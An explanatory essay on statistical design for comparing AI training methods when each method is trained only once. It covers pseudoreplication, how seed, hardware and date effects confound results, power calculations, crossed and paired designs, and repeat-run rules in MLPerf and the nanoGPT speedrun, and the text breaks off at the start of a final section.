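# Single training runs as unreplicated treatments: can comparisons of AI training methods separate the method from the seed, the hardware and the date?

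## What a training run is, and what a comparison of single runs confounds

Developers of large AI models run experiments to choose among training methods. A method is whatever they change on purpose, such as the optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments), the mixture of training text, the reward, or a safety procedure. They usually train one model with the old method and one with the new, give both the same test, and attribute the difference in score to the method. But each model also had its own random numbers and was trained on particular chips in a particular month, and any of these might change its score. Developers stop at one run per method mainly because of cost. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that training a frontier language model now takes tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), and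 that developers have to settle design questions at a scale where they can train a model only once.

Whether we can still learn anything about the method from such a comparison is a question of experimental design, a branch of statistics that developed through agricultural experiments.

### Where chance and circumstance enter a run

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, which starts with weights that a computer picks at random and ends with one trained model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes this process for BERT, an early and fairly small language model from Google. The code drew the starting weights from a bell curve with mean 0, standard deviation 0.02 and its tails cut off. It then shuffled the training text (books and English Wikipedia) and fed it to the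 model in batches of 256 sequences. After each batch, the optimizer adjusted every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions of the text. Training one model took two million of these steps and about four and a half days on 16 of Google's own chips.

The starting weights and the shuffled order of the text both come from a seed, a single number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices. Changing the seed changes both. Each adjustment to the weights depends on the earlier ones, so runs with different seeds end with different weights. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 BERT models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training text, because the seed's effect can't be estimated from a single model.

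Chance can affect more of the training in the later stages. After pretraining, the long first stage on general text, comes post-training, which is usually fine-tuning on chosen examples followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The attempts are random samples, and an early lucky one changes what the model tries next, so chance affects the content of the training data as well as its order. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of small reinforcement-learning agents in a grid world, the seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random actions the agent takes while learning.

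Training runs with identical code, data and seed can still differ, which is called nondeterminism. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip, the version of the software library and how engineers divide the work over a cluster. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work in which fixing the seed and the other random components reproduced a result exactly on the same machine, but not on a different one.

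The date of a training run stands in for anything else that may have changed between runs, such as a library update, a fresh copy of the data or a bug fix. Sellam and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their 25 models with the original BERT. The original's exact training text was no longer available, so they used a more recent collection made in the same way, and they also changed a few settings. The original beat all 25 on a test of recognizing duplicate questions but scored below them on a reading test. They suspect that both randomness and differences in the set-up contributed, but nobody can say how much each did, because there is only one original BERT.

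König and colleagues use the word "recipe" for all the controllable settings of a run, including architecture, data and seeds. The method is one part of the recipe. Two runs with the same recipe can still produce different models because of variation that nobody controls.

### Fields, lakes and pseudoreplication

The vocabulary for this problem comes from agriculture. The Six Sigma Handbook explains that a plot was once a piece of ground, and a treatment was something like an application of fertilizer. Suppose a farmer fertilizes the east field but not the west field, weighs a thousand ears of corn from each at harvest, and finds that the eastern ears are heavier. The east field may also have better soil or more sun. Because fertilizer and field vary together, the farmer can't separate their effects, which statisticians call confounding. Weighing another ten thousand ears would not help,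 because they would come from the same two fields.

Weisstein's *Experimental Unit* defines an experimental unit as the smallest division of the material to which the experimenter independently assigns a treatment. One unit may supply many measurements. The farmer has two units. A second fertilized field, chosen independently of the first, would be a replicate.

Statisticians considered all this settled by 1930, when R. A. Fisher and J. Wishart wrote that nobody would any longer dream of judging a treatment from one treated and one untreated plot. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) opens with their remark because ecologists were still judging treatments this way. In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether oak leaves rot faster than maple leaves under a metre of lake water. The researcher puts eight bags of maple leaves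 in one small patch of the lake bed and eight bags of oak leaves in the patch next to it, weighs what is left a month later, and runs a significance test on the sixteen bags. Because the patches might have differed anyway, the test can establish only that maple leaves in the first patch decay at a different rate from oak leaves in the second.

Hurlbert named the error pseudoreplication. He defined it as using inferential statistics to test for a treatment effect when "treatments are not replicated (though samples may be)", or when the replicates are not statistically independent. He found it in 27 percent of 176 experimental studies in ecology, and in 48 percent of those that used inferential statistics.

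The definition depends on both the design and the test. Hurlbert called experiments with one unit per treatment "neither surprising nor bad" where the units are whole lakes or where replication is very expensive. He objected to the "unmerited veneer of rigor" that a misapplied significance test lends them. Twenty years later, he also pointed out that valid tests exist for certain kinds of experiment without replicated treatments. So a developer who trains one model per method and reports two scores has made no statistical error, but it is an error to compute a margin of error from the test questions and treat it as a margin of error on the method.

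In that misreading, the training run is the field and the test questions are the ears of corn. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives students a computing example, in which someone who simulates a million data packets in a single run has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The tutorial's safe default is to reduce each run to one number and do the statistics on those numbers. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) applies the same rule to language models. Its unit of replication is a training run from one seed, and it treats checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, as repeated measurements of one run.

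### One gap and four unknowns

A simple model makes the difficulty exact. The score of one trained model is a sum:

score = mean + method effect + seed effect + hardware effect + date effect + measurement error

The mean is the general level of scores on the test. The method effect is the average amount a method adds to the mean across all possible runs with that method. The seed, hardware and date effects are the amounts a particular run's score gains or loses because of its random numbers, its chips and cluster, and when it took place. Measurement error is all the error introduced after training, because the test has a limited number of questions and a model that samples its answers at random may answer the same question differently each time.

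With one run for method A and one for method B, subtracting the scores removes the mean and leaves:

gap = difference in method + difference in seed + difference in hardware + difference in date + difference in measurement error

The experimenter can estimate the typical size of the measurement error from the variation between questions, but cannot tell from the data how the rest of the gap divides among method, seed, hardware and date. Suppose that, leaving measurement error aside, B leads by 0.8 points. The method may have contributed all of it, or it may have lowered B's score by 0.3 points while the seed added 0.6, the hardware 0.1 and the date 0.4. Both explanations fit the data exactly, as does any other set of four contributions that adds up to 0.8.

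The experimenter also can't learn from these runs how large the seed effects tend to be. An estimate of run-to-run spread uses the distances between runs of one method and their average. With k runs per method, k − 1 of those distances are free to vary, and this number is called the degrees of freedom. When k = 1, it is zero. A single run equals its own average, so the usual formula for a standard deviation divides zero by zero. The spread is then unknown, but it is easy to assume that it is small. Hurlbert stresses that taking more samples from each unit adds no degrees of freedom. He cites Fisher's view that the main purpose of replication is to supply an estimate of error, and that no other method can do this.

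Repeating runs separates the method from the seed more easily than from the hardware or date. Each new run can have a new seed, so seed effects tend to average out. Five runs of method A on one cluster in March and five of method B on another cluster in June would give a decent estimate of the spread between seeds, but method, cluster and month would still vary together. Hurlbert describes a laboratory equivalent, in which an experimenter keeps the tanks for each treatment in a separate temperature-controlled room and somebody spills formaldehyde on the floor of one room. The spill affects every tank in that room about equally, so it can't be detected from the spread among them. Avoiding this problem requires designing the comparison so that the methods are mixed across places and dates.

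The model assumes that the effects add, which is an important simplification. A method may help with some seeds and hurt with others, or help only on certain data. König and colleagues cite cases where conclusions about data selection reverse when other training settings change. They therefore define a treatment effect relative to a recipe, as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Since their recipe includes the seeds, a literal reading gives the effect of a method at one particular seed, which few people want to know. Sellam and colleagues instead average over seeds, which is closer to what people mean when they call a method better.

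### A gap of 0.8 points

Suppose model A answers 70.4 percent of 100,000 questions correctly and model B 71.2 percent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the variance that the questions contribute to a given run's score as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the accuracy and m the number of questions. Here that is about 0.7 × 0.3 / 100,000, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.14 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 0.2 points, so the gap of 0.8 points is about four standard errors. Chance in the choice of questions would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand tries.

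Now let the run-to-run standard deviation, written σ, be 0.5 points: train the same method again with a new seed, and the score typically moves by about that much. Variances add, and each of the two runs brings its own:

√(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = √0.54 ≈ 0.73

The gap has shrunk from four standard errors to about 1.1. Two runs of the same method would differ by 0.8 points or more in over a quarter of cases.

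The 0.5 has to be an assumption, because the two runs provide no estimate of it. If σ were 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.24, and the gap would still be more than three standard errors. Much of the disagreement over single-run comparisons is about which of these values is realistic for the model and test in question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives one indication from fine-tuning, where the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error from the questions. In the example above, that ratio is more than three. The experimenters had been making comparisons of the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y" and realized that they had never checked whether running A twice would give x both times.

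A longer test makes the mistake worse. Hurlbert works through a case in which a herbicide has no effect whatever on beetles, but the treated and untreated halves of the field happen to hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. With three samples from each half, a test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm 6 percent of the time. With 300 samples it does so 88 percent of the time. When he instead assigns the treatment at random to many small plots, the rate stays at 5 percent however many plots he uses. The same arithmetic applies to two runs of one method, with σ at 0.5 points and a test that counts only the error from the questions:

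| Questions | Standard error from questions | Standard error including run-to-run spread | Chance of declaring two runs of the same method different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 86% |

The third column never falls below 0.71, however long the test.

### "This model is better" and "this method is better"

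Two runs of one method produce two different models, and one of them is probably a little better at the test, so in a sense the 59 percent are not false alarms. The four standard errors in the example are sound evidence that model B beats model A, and are misleading only when taken as evidence that method B beats method A. Sellam and colleagues call the trained model the "artifact" and what produced it the "procedure", and they warn that findings about an artifact may not carry over to its procedure.

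Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one trained classifier into every unit, so it needs the most accurate classifier, however it was produced. A company that sells a mail program with a junk filter that learns from each user's mail needs the better learning algorithm, because the algorithm will run afresh for every customer. An AI developer faces the first problem when choosing which of two finished models to release, and the second when choosing a method for the next, larger run. For the choice of method, the relevant figure in the example is 1.1.

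Dietterich argues that a fair comparison of algorithms has to run each of them several times, because the choice of training data and the algorithm's internal randomness both affect the result. He examined McNemar's test, which takes one trained model from each algorithm and looks at the questions that only one of the two gets right. The test does not measure either source of variation, and he advises using it only where one believes both are small. He still recommends it for algorithms that are too expensive to run more than once, because it is the only one of his five candidates with an acceptable rate of false alarms in that situation. The recommendation is reasonable, but it depends on a belief that σ is small, and a single pair of runs provides no evidence for that belief.

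Most recent advice on error bars for language models is about comparing models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models and much of the noise then cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise of sampling answers, and shows how much reducing both can help. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to reach significance. Pairing the questions and averaging over many sampled answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

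Repeated answers reduce uncertainty less for a single model's score than for a paired comparison. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculates that on one code benchmark unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by 14 percent in the median case and 23 percent at best, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited set of problems. The two results are compatible because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty between questions, so the randomness of the answers makes up a larger share of what remains.

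None of these refinements changes σ. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs diverge from the same checkpoint, and the experimenter tracks both on 500 software-repair tasks. In a paired analysis, one run leads the other by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each run's answers over five consecutive checkpoints raises the lead to 3.5 standard errors. The averaging is legitimate, and it is convincing evidence that one run did better than the other. But the five checkpoints of each run share a seed, a cluster and a week, so under the rule in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* they are five measurements of one unit, and the comparison still has one run on each side.

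To support a claim about a training method, researchers need to repeat the training and measure how much the result varies. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains language models to imitate individual learners, calls this "method-level variance". The researchers reran both stages of their training from scratch with new seeds and recorded how much the headline score changed. They give no such figure for the commercial models in the same comparison, which they had not trained and could not retrain.

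## The case for repeating every run, and the design it calls for

Some researchers hold that every claim about a method needs replicates, because you can't tell how large σ is from a single pair of runs. Two papers did the most to bring this argument into machine learning. The earlier one came from reinforcement learning, where σ was too large to overlook.

### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

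Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm (TRPO, which limits how far each update may change the agent's behaviour) and the same settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016. Papers in the field commonly averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best few of several, so a gap like this could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a better algorithm.

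Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the groups differ far more in some splits than in others. The experiment therefore shows that such a gap can arise, but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested for a difference, so any significant result was a false alarm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test (a version that allows the two groups to have different spreads) raised a false alarm slightly more often than the nominal 5 percent. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs, did so about 10 percent of the time. They also got a false alarm, with p = 0.031, when they compared an algorithm with itself using five seeds per group.

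Five runs per method and a suitable test keep false alarms roughly under control, but they don't reliably detect real differences. In another comparison by Colas and colleagues, two variants of an algorithm averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points over five seeds each, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated a 51 percent chance of missing a true difference of that size with five seeds, and when they ran ten seeds each, the test gave p = 0.0037.

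Henderson and colleagues also found that scores varied between implementations of the same algorithm, which running more seeds would not average out. They ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings on HalfCheetah, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. Anyone who compared a new method in one codebase with a baseline in another would have confounded the method with the code.

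They advised running many trials with different seeds and testing for significance, but declined to name a number of trials. They suggested finding it by power analysis, which involves raising all the scores by a fixed proportion, such as a quarter, resampling them many times, and seeing how often a test detects the improvement. If it seldom does, more trials are needed. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) applies almost the same procedure to language models, and also bases the number of runs on the observed variance. In reinforcement learning, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to discard the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging, and to report bootstrap intervals. Under that analysis, several well-known improvements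 on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed.

### Varying more than the seed

The second paper, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), argues that changing only the seed for the initial weights, then the usual good practice, leaves most of the chance variation in results unaccounted for. The researchers used five fairly small tasks, two of which involved fine-tuning BERT. They varied one source of randomness at a time, training 200 times for each. The largest source was the sampling of the data, which determines which examples land in the training and test sets. The initial weights generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the data. The search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) contributed about as much as the initial weights.

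Fixing a source of randomness looks like good experimental control, but it means that all the runs share one accident. Suppose that each score has variance V and that any two runs have correlation ρ because of what they share. The variance of the average of k runs is then

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

The first term shrinks as k grows. The second approaches ρV, so k such runs never give more precision than 1/ρ independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, up to a hundred runs gave no more precision than two fully independent runs, even on the most favourable task. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, a hundred runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. Repeating the search for every run would have been better still, but it took 1,070 hours of computing, compared with 21 hours without repeating it.

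They also simulated how often common ways of choosing a winner go wrong. A typical published improvement on these tasks was about 2σ, so they used that as the threshold for declaring one method better. With a single run per method, this rule produced about 10 percent false positives and missed about 75 percent of the differences worth finding. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold missed about 90 percent, because the threshold wasn't adjusted for the average's much greater precision. They preferred to estimate the probability that A beats B when each trains once, and to accept A if that probability is clearly above one half and could plausibly exceed 0.75. This missed about 30 percent, with about 5 percent false positives.

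These simulations use variances measured on small models, and every BERT run started from the same pretrained weights because repeating the pretraining would have cost too much. The percentages don't transfer to frontier models, but the argument about shared accidents does because it is only algebra. Later guidance has kept that argument, and Ulmer and colleagues repeat the advice to vary as many sources of randomness as possible. For large training runs, the things that several runs might share should include the cluster and the week.

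### Crossing methods with clusters and weeks

The full design starts with the assignment of runs. Krishnamachari gives two rules for experiments on real machines, where temperature, background load and software drift over time. The first is to group trials that share a condition into blocks and run every method within each block. The second is to randomize the order within each block, so that the baseline does not always run in the morning and the new method in the afternoon.

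For training runs, a natural block is one cluster in one week. Each block contains one run of method A and one of method B, with new seeds in every block. The two runs may have to share the cluster or take turns on it, so a coin toss decides which method gets which machines or which start date. Suppose there are two clusters and two weeks, hence four blocks and eight runs. Suppose also that B truly adds 0.3 points, the second cluster adds 0.4 and the second week adds 0.2. Leaving out the luck of the seeds, the scores are:

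| | Cluster 1, week 1 | Cluster 2, week 1 | Cluster 1, week 2 | Cluster 2, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70.0 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Method B | 70.3 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 70.9 |

B minus A is 0.3 in every column, because the cluster and the week add the same amount to both runs in a block. The same eight runs also show a difference of 0.4 between clusters, with week and method held fixed, and 0.2 between weeks, with cluster and method held fixed. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every method is run on every cluster in every week. With real scores, seed effects add noise to all three estimates. Estimating the general level and the effects of method, cluster and week uses four of the eight degrees of freedom, which leaves four for estimating σ.

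Suppose that method A had run only on cluster 1 in week 1 and method B only on cluster 2 in week 2. The gap would be 0.9 points, of which the method contributed a third. More seeds would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but they wouldn't separate the method's 0.3 points from the rest.

The damage is easy to calculate. Let τ be the typical spread between clusters, and let each method have k seeds on a cluster of its own. The variance of the gap between the two averages is

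2σ²/k + 2τ²

and only the first term depends on k. Take σ = 0.5 points and, purely for illustration, τ = 0.3. With 100 seeds per method the true standard error is 0.43 points, and it could never fall below 0.42. A t-test on the 200 scores would put it at 0.07, because the scores within each cluster contain no trace of τ. If the methods were in fact equally good, that test would declare a difference about three times in four. This is pseudoreplication, with the cluster as the experimental unit.

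A developer with only four runs can cross the methods with the clusters and weeks. A runs on cluster 1 and B on cluster 2 in the first week, and they swap clusters in the second. Using the numbers in the table, B averages 70.6 and A averages 70.3, so the difference is again 0.3. This is the smallest Latin-square design, a type Krishnamachari recommends for balancing two nuisance factors. Four runs are just enough to estimate the four quantities, which leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating σ. The estimate also depends on the effects being additive. If the second cluster got a faulty software update in the second week, the fault would affect only method A, and the developer could not tell from the data whether the fault or the method was responsible.

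Random assignment, unlike balance alone, gives the developer a test that needs no assumption about how clusters or weeks behave. If the two methods are equivalent, each coin toss was equally likely to favour either one, so every pattern of winners in n blocks has probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance that one of two equivalent methods wins all six of six blocks is therefore 2/64, or about 3 percent. With five blocks it is 2/32, just over 6 percent, so a developer needs at least six blocks to reach the usual 5 percent level by counting wins.

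Both methods also have to be tuned equally, with the same number of trial settings and the same rule for choosing among them. If a team tries fifty learning rates for its new method and gives the baseline the default, the difference in score reflects both the method and the tuning, and repeating the runs with new seeds will not separate them. Using the same learning rate for both methods is not equal tuning, because that rate may suit one method better. Henderson and colleagues add that a baseline should at least match its originally published performance before anyone claims to have beaten it.

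Once runs are assigned correctly, the analysis is short. Each run contributes one number, and the developer takes the difference between methods within each block, then computes the average difference and its standard error. Because some long training runs crash or diverge, Krishnamachari also advises deciding in advance which failures justify leaving a run out, and reporting how many there were. A method that diverges one time in ten has a defect, and dropping those runs would hide it.

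### How many runs

How many runs a comparison needs depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Call that difference δ, and suppose for now that σ is known and the runs are independent. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To keep false alarms at 5 percent, the developer declares a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap scatters around the true one, and in 80 percent of experiments it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. A true difference therefore has an 80 percent chance of passing the test, which is its power, if it is as large as 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

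δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7(σ/δ)²

The number grows with the square of σ/δ, so halving the difference one wants to detect quadruples the bill. In practice the developer must also estimate σ from the same runs. That calls for the t-distribution, whose thresholds are higher when the runs are few. The last column makes this correction:

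| True difference | Runs per method, σ known | Runs per method, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 |
| σ | 16 | 17 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |
| 3σ | 2 | 4 |

The correction makes little difference when the difference between methods is small. It matters most when that difference is large, because the formula alone then gives so few runs that σ can barely be estimated. In the earlier example of a 0.8-point lead with σ at 0.5, the correction raises the number of runs per method from 7 to 8.

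Published recommendations fit this arithmetic if we allow for their different targets. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs of each method. They aim to detect a 75 percent chance that A beats B in single runs. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.95σ, for which the formula gives 18 runs at 80 percent power. Most of the gap between 18 and 29 arises because they ask for 95 percent power. Krishnamachari's rule of thumb for students is at least 10 seeds, and preferably 30. Ten runs per method would detect a difference of about 1.3σ 80 percent of the time. Detecting the typical published improvement in Bouthillier and colleagues' survey, about 2σ, would take six runs per method.

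All these numbers are for one planned comparison. A team that tests twenty methods that have no effect at the 5 percent level should expect one to pass by chance. Colas and colleagues advise dividing the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, which makes each test stricter and so requires more runs.

### When sharing seeds helps

A developer can sometimes get the same precision from fewer runs by giving both methods the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on a shared seed, the variance of one difference is

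σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The number of runs needed is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − ρ. For a difference of σ, a correlation of 0.5 reduces 16 runs per method to 8, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to 2, before the correction for estimating the spread. If ρ is zero, sharing seeds does not reduce the number of runs needed.

Blocks work the same way. Two runs in one block share an effect with variance τ², so their correlation is τ²/(σ² + τ²). Substituting this correlation and the total variance, σ² + τ², into the formula gives a variance of 2σ² for the difference between the two runs. The effects of the cluster and the week cancel, leaving only the variation between runs within a block.

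Whether a shared seed produces any correlation depends on what it fixes in the two runs. If the methods differ only in how the learning rate declines towards the end of training, runs with the same seed start from the same weights and see the same text in the same order, so an unlucky order may hurt both. If the methods differ in architecture, the seed fills two differently shaped sets of weights with numbers that don't correspond, and Bouthillier and colleagues note that pairing the initial weights would not help much. Pairing the order of the text would not help much either when the two methods train on different text.

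Krishnamachari points out that pairing can also fail when two methods use different numbers of random values. A program draws random numbers from its seed in sequence, so if method B uses one more than method A at some early step, everything random after that step differs between them, even though the logs list the same seed. The remedy is to generate the shared randomness, such as the order of the data, once, in advance, and to give each method a separate stream for its internal choices. This only partly works in reinforcement learning, because each agent's actions determine what it sees next.

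Shared seeds may also fail to produce correlation if training magnifies the small initial difference between the methods until the two runs are effectively unrelated, even when the runs match in every other respect. The correlation, ρ, has to be measured for language models.

Unnecessary pairing does little harm unless there are few runs, so Bouthillier and colleagues are nearly right to advise pairing whenever in doubt on the ground that it can't hurt. A paired analysis of n pairs has n − 1 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired analysis of the same runs has 2(n − 1). With three runs per method, the gap must exceed 4.3 estimated standard errors in the paired test but only 2.8 in the unpaired one. With ten runs per method, the thresholds are 2.26 and 2.10.

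### What three runs reveal about σ

Every calculation so far needs a value for σ, and many papers take it from three runs. Three runs are far better than one for estimating a mean. For estimating a spread they are very weak. If scores follow a bell curve and s is the standard deviation computed from n runs, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 3, the middle 95 percent of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. Solving for σ gives an interval from s√(2/7.38) to s√(2/0.051), or about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. The interval narrows quickly at first, and then slowly:

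| Runs | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Three runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points are compatible with a true standard deviation, σ, anywhere from 0.26 to 3.1 points. Since the required number of runs depends on σ², a plan based on those three runs could call for about four times too many runs or about a fortieth of the number needed. The plan is more likely to call for too few runs, because three runs understate σ 63 percent of the time.

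Colas and colleagues calculated that if a five-run pilot gives an estimate 40 percent too low, which is unlucky but not unusual, the experimenter will plan 7 runs per algorithm when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more in the main experiment than the formula prescribes.

Twenty pilot runs are not feasible for a large model, but the developer can pool smaller sets of runs to estimate σ. If σ is about the same for both methods, pooling the spread within each gives four degrees of freedom from three runs of each method, as many as five runs of one method would give. The developer can also include the spread among past repeated runs of a similar recipe. This requires judging that the old recipe was similar enough, which seems safer than trusting three scores that happened to fall close together.

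### Where the rules demand repeats

Some benchmarks require repeated runs. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a given quality. *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, the paper that introduced it, argues that special rules are needed partly because training is stochastic and the time to reach the target varies widely. Each submission must therefore include a minimum number of runs. According to Dell Technologies, the minimum in the v3.0 round of 2023 was 3 for the large language model, 5 for image classification, 10 for speech recognition and 40 for segmenting medical images. In the latest round, v6.0, AMD's instructions for reproducing its result on fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, also include ten runs.

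In its account of the previous year's round, Dell Technologies explains that the numbers depend on the variance of the result, how likely a run is to reach the target, and what a run costs. Cost was evidently the deciding factor for the large language model, which has the lowest minimum on the list. Three runs are enough to prevent a submitter from reporting one lucky time, but they give very little information about the spread. In MLPerf, the treatment is the hardware and software rather than the training method, and a checker verifies that each submission learns at about the same rate as the reference. Running all the repeats on one system is therefore not a flaw in MLPerf, though it would be in a comparison of optimizers.

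The modded-nanoGPT speedrun is closer to the comparisons that AI developers make. It is a public contest to train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs, as fast as possible, to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, where a lower loss means better predictions. According to the project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by late 2025. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes the contest as a small-scale version of pretraining research. The Muon optimizer, which came out of the contest, has since been used to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2.

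A faster method usually ends slightly above or below the target loss depending on the seed, so an entrant could keep trying seeds until one run passed. To prevent this, the *modded nanogpt* rules, as of early 2025, apply the target to the method's mean loss, and entrants must submit enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean is no higher than 3.28. A newer track of the contest fixes everything except the optimizer and its settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect, an AI company whose agents compete in that track, reports that results must clear a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking". OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest for very small models, also sets a minimum margin. According to its documentation, hosted by Mintlify, a new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss), and entrants must demonstrate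 the improvement at p < 0.01.

One entrant's practice shows how such a rule shapes research. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that every idea first got a single run, which eliminated about a third of them. One of the rejected ideas made training 15 percent faster but left the loss 0.04 nats too high. Most of the surviving ideas got eight runs each, and the noise floor was about 0.0014 nats. If that figure is the spread between single runs (σ), the rejected idea missed by nearly 30σ, and a second run would have been unnecessary. Eight runs per version can detect a difference of about 1.5σ, or 0.002 nats, with 80 percent power. To satisfy the record rule, eight runs would have to average about 0.0015 nats below the target.

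This is practical for the speedrun because a run takes minutes. Even so, its p-value accounts only for variation among the submitted runs. Eight runs with different seeds, all on one machine in one afternoon, could meet the required p-value, but they would share any effects peculiar to that machine and that afternoon.

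## The case that one run per method is often enough

A speedrun entrant can repeat a two-minute run eight times in an afternoon, but a developer whose runs take months has to decide how much to conclude from one run of each method. There are good arguments that one run of each is sometimes enough.

### Borrowing σ from earlier runs

A developer can't estimate σ from one run of each method, but may be able to estimate it from other runs. Suppose the developer knows from many runs of a similar recipe that σ is 0.5 points. The gap between two runs of the same method then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 points, and it exceeds 1.4 points (1.96 standard deviations) only about 5 percent of the time. Luck with the seed would produce a lead of at least 2 points in fewer than 1 percent of comparisons, so a lead that large is good evidence even with one run of each method.

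Single runs can reliably detect only large effects. With σ at 0.5, a true difference has to be about 2 points to have an 80 percent chance of passing this test. The observed difference needed to pass rises to 1.5 points if the developer estimated σ from twenty earlier runs, 1.6 with ten and 3.0 with three.

The calculation assumes that σ is the same for both methods, which may be badly wrong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) found that σ was about three times as large with 16-bit weights as with a 4-bit format. If the two formats were equally good, someone who measured σ on the 4-bit runs and assumed it for both would wrongly find a difference 38 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

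σ may not carry over to a larger model either. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize sentences with the same meaning. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. A threshold based on the smaller model would wrongly separate nearly half of all pairs of identically trained larger models.

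A borrowed σ also reflects only what varied among the earlier runs, which may all have used the same cluster or taken place in the same month. Borrowing therefore works best for a small change to a familiar recipe at a familiar scale. Developers have the least reason to trust it for an unfamiliar method at an untried scale, which is where they would most like to use it.

A developer with no earlier estimate of σ to borrow can sometimes estimate it without repeating any recipe. Hurlbert, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, describes a field trial with one plot at each of several fertilizer rates, where the researcher fits a straight line to the yields and treats the scatter around it as error. A developer could likewise train one model at each of six proportions of computer code in the training text, which leaves four degrees of freedom for estimating σ. If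 the true relationship is curved, the scatter overstates the error and makes the test too cautious, which is safer than making it too lenient.

Hurlbert's other example crosses two treatments, with one unit for each combination. Similarly, a developer could train one model with an old optimizer and one with a new optimizer on each of six data mixtures. This gives six runs per optimizer without repeating any combination of optimizer and mixture. The developer could then compare the average difference between the optimizers with how much that difference varies across mixtures.

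### When the spread comes from the test

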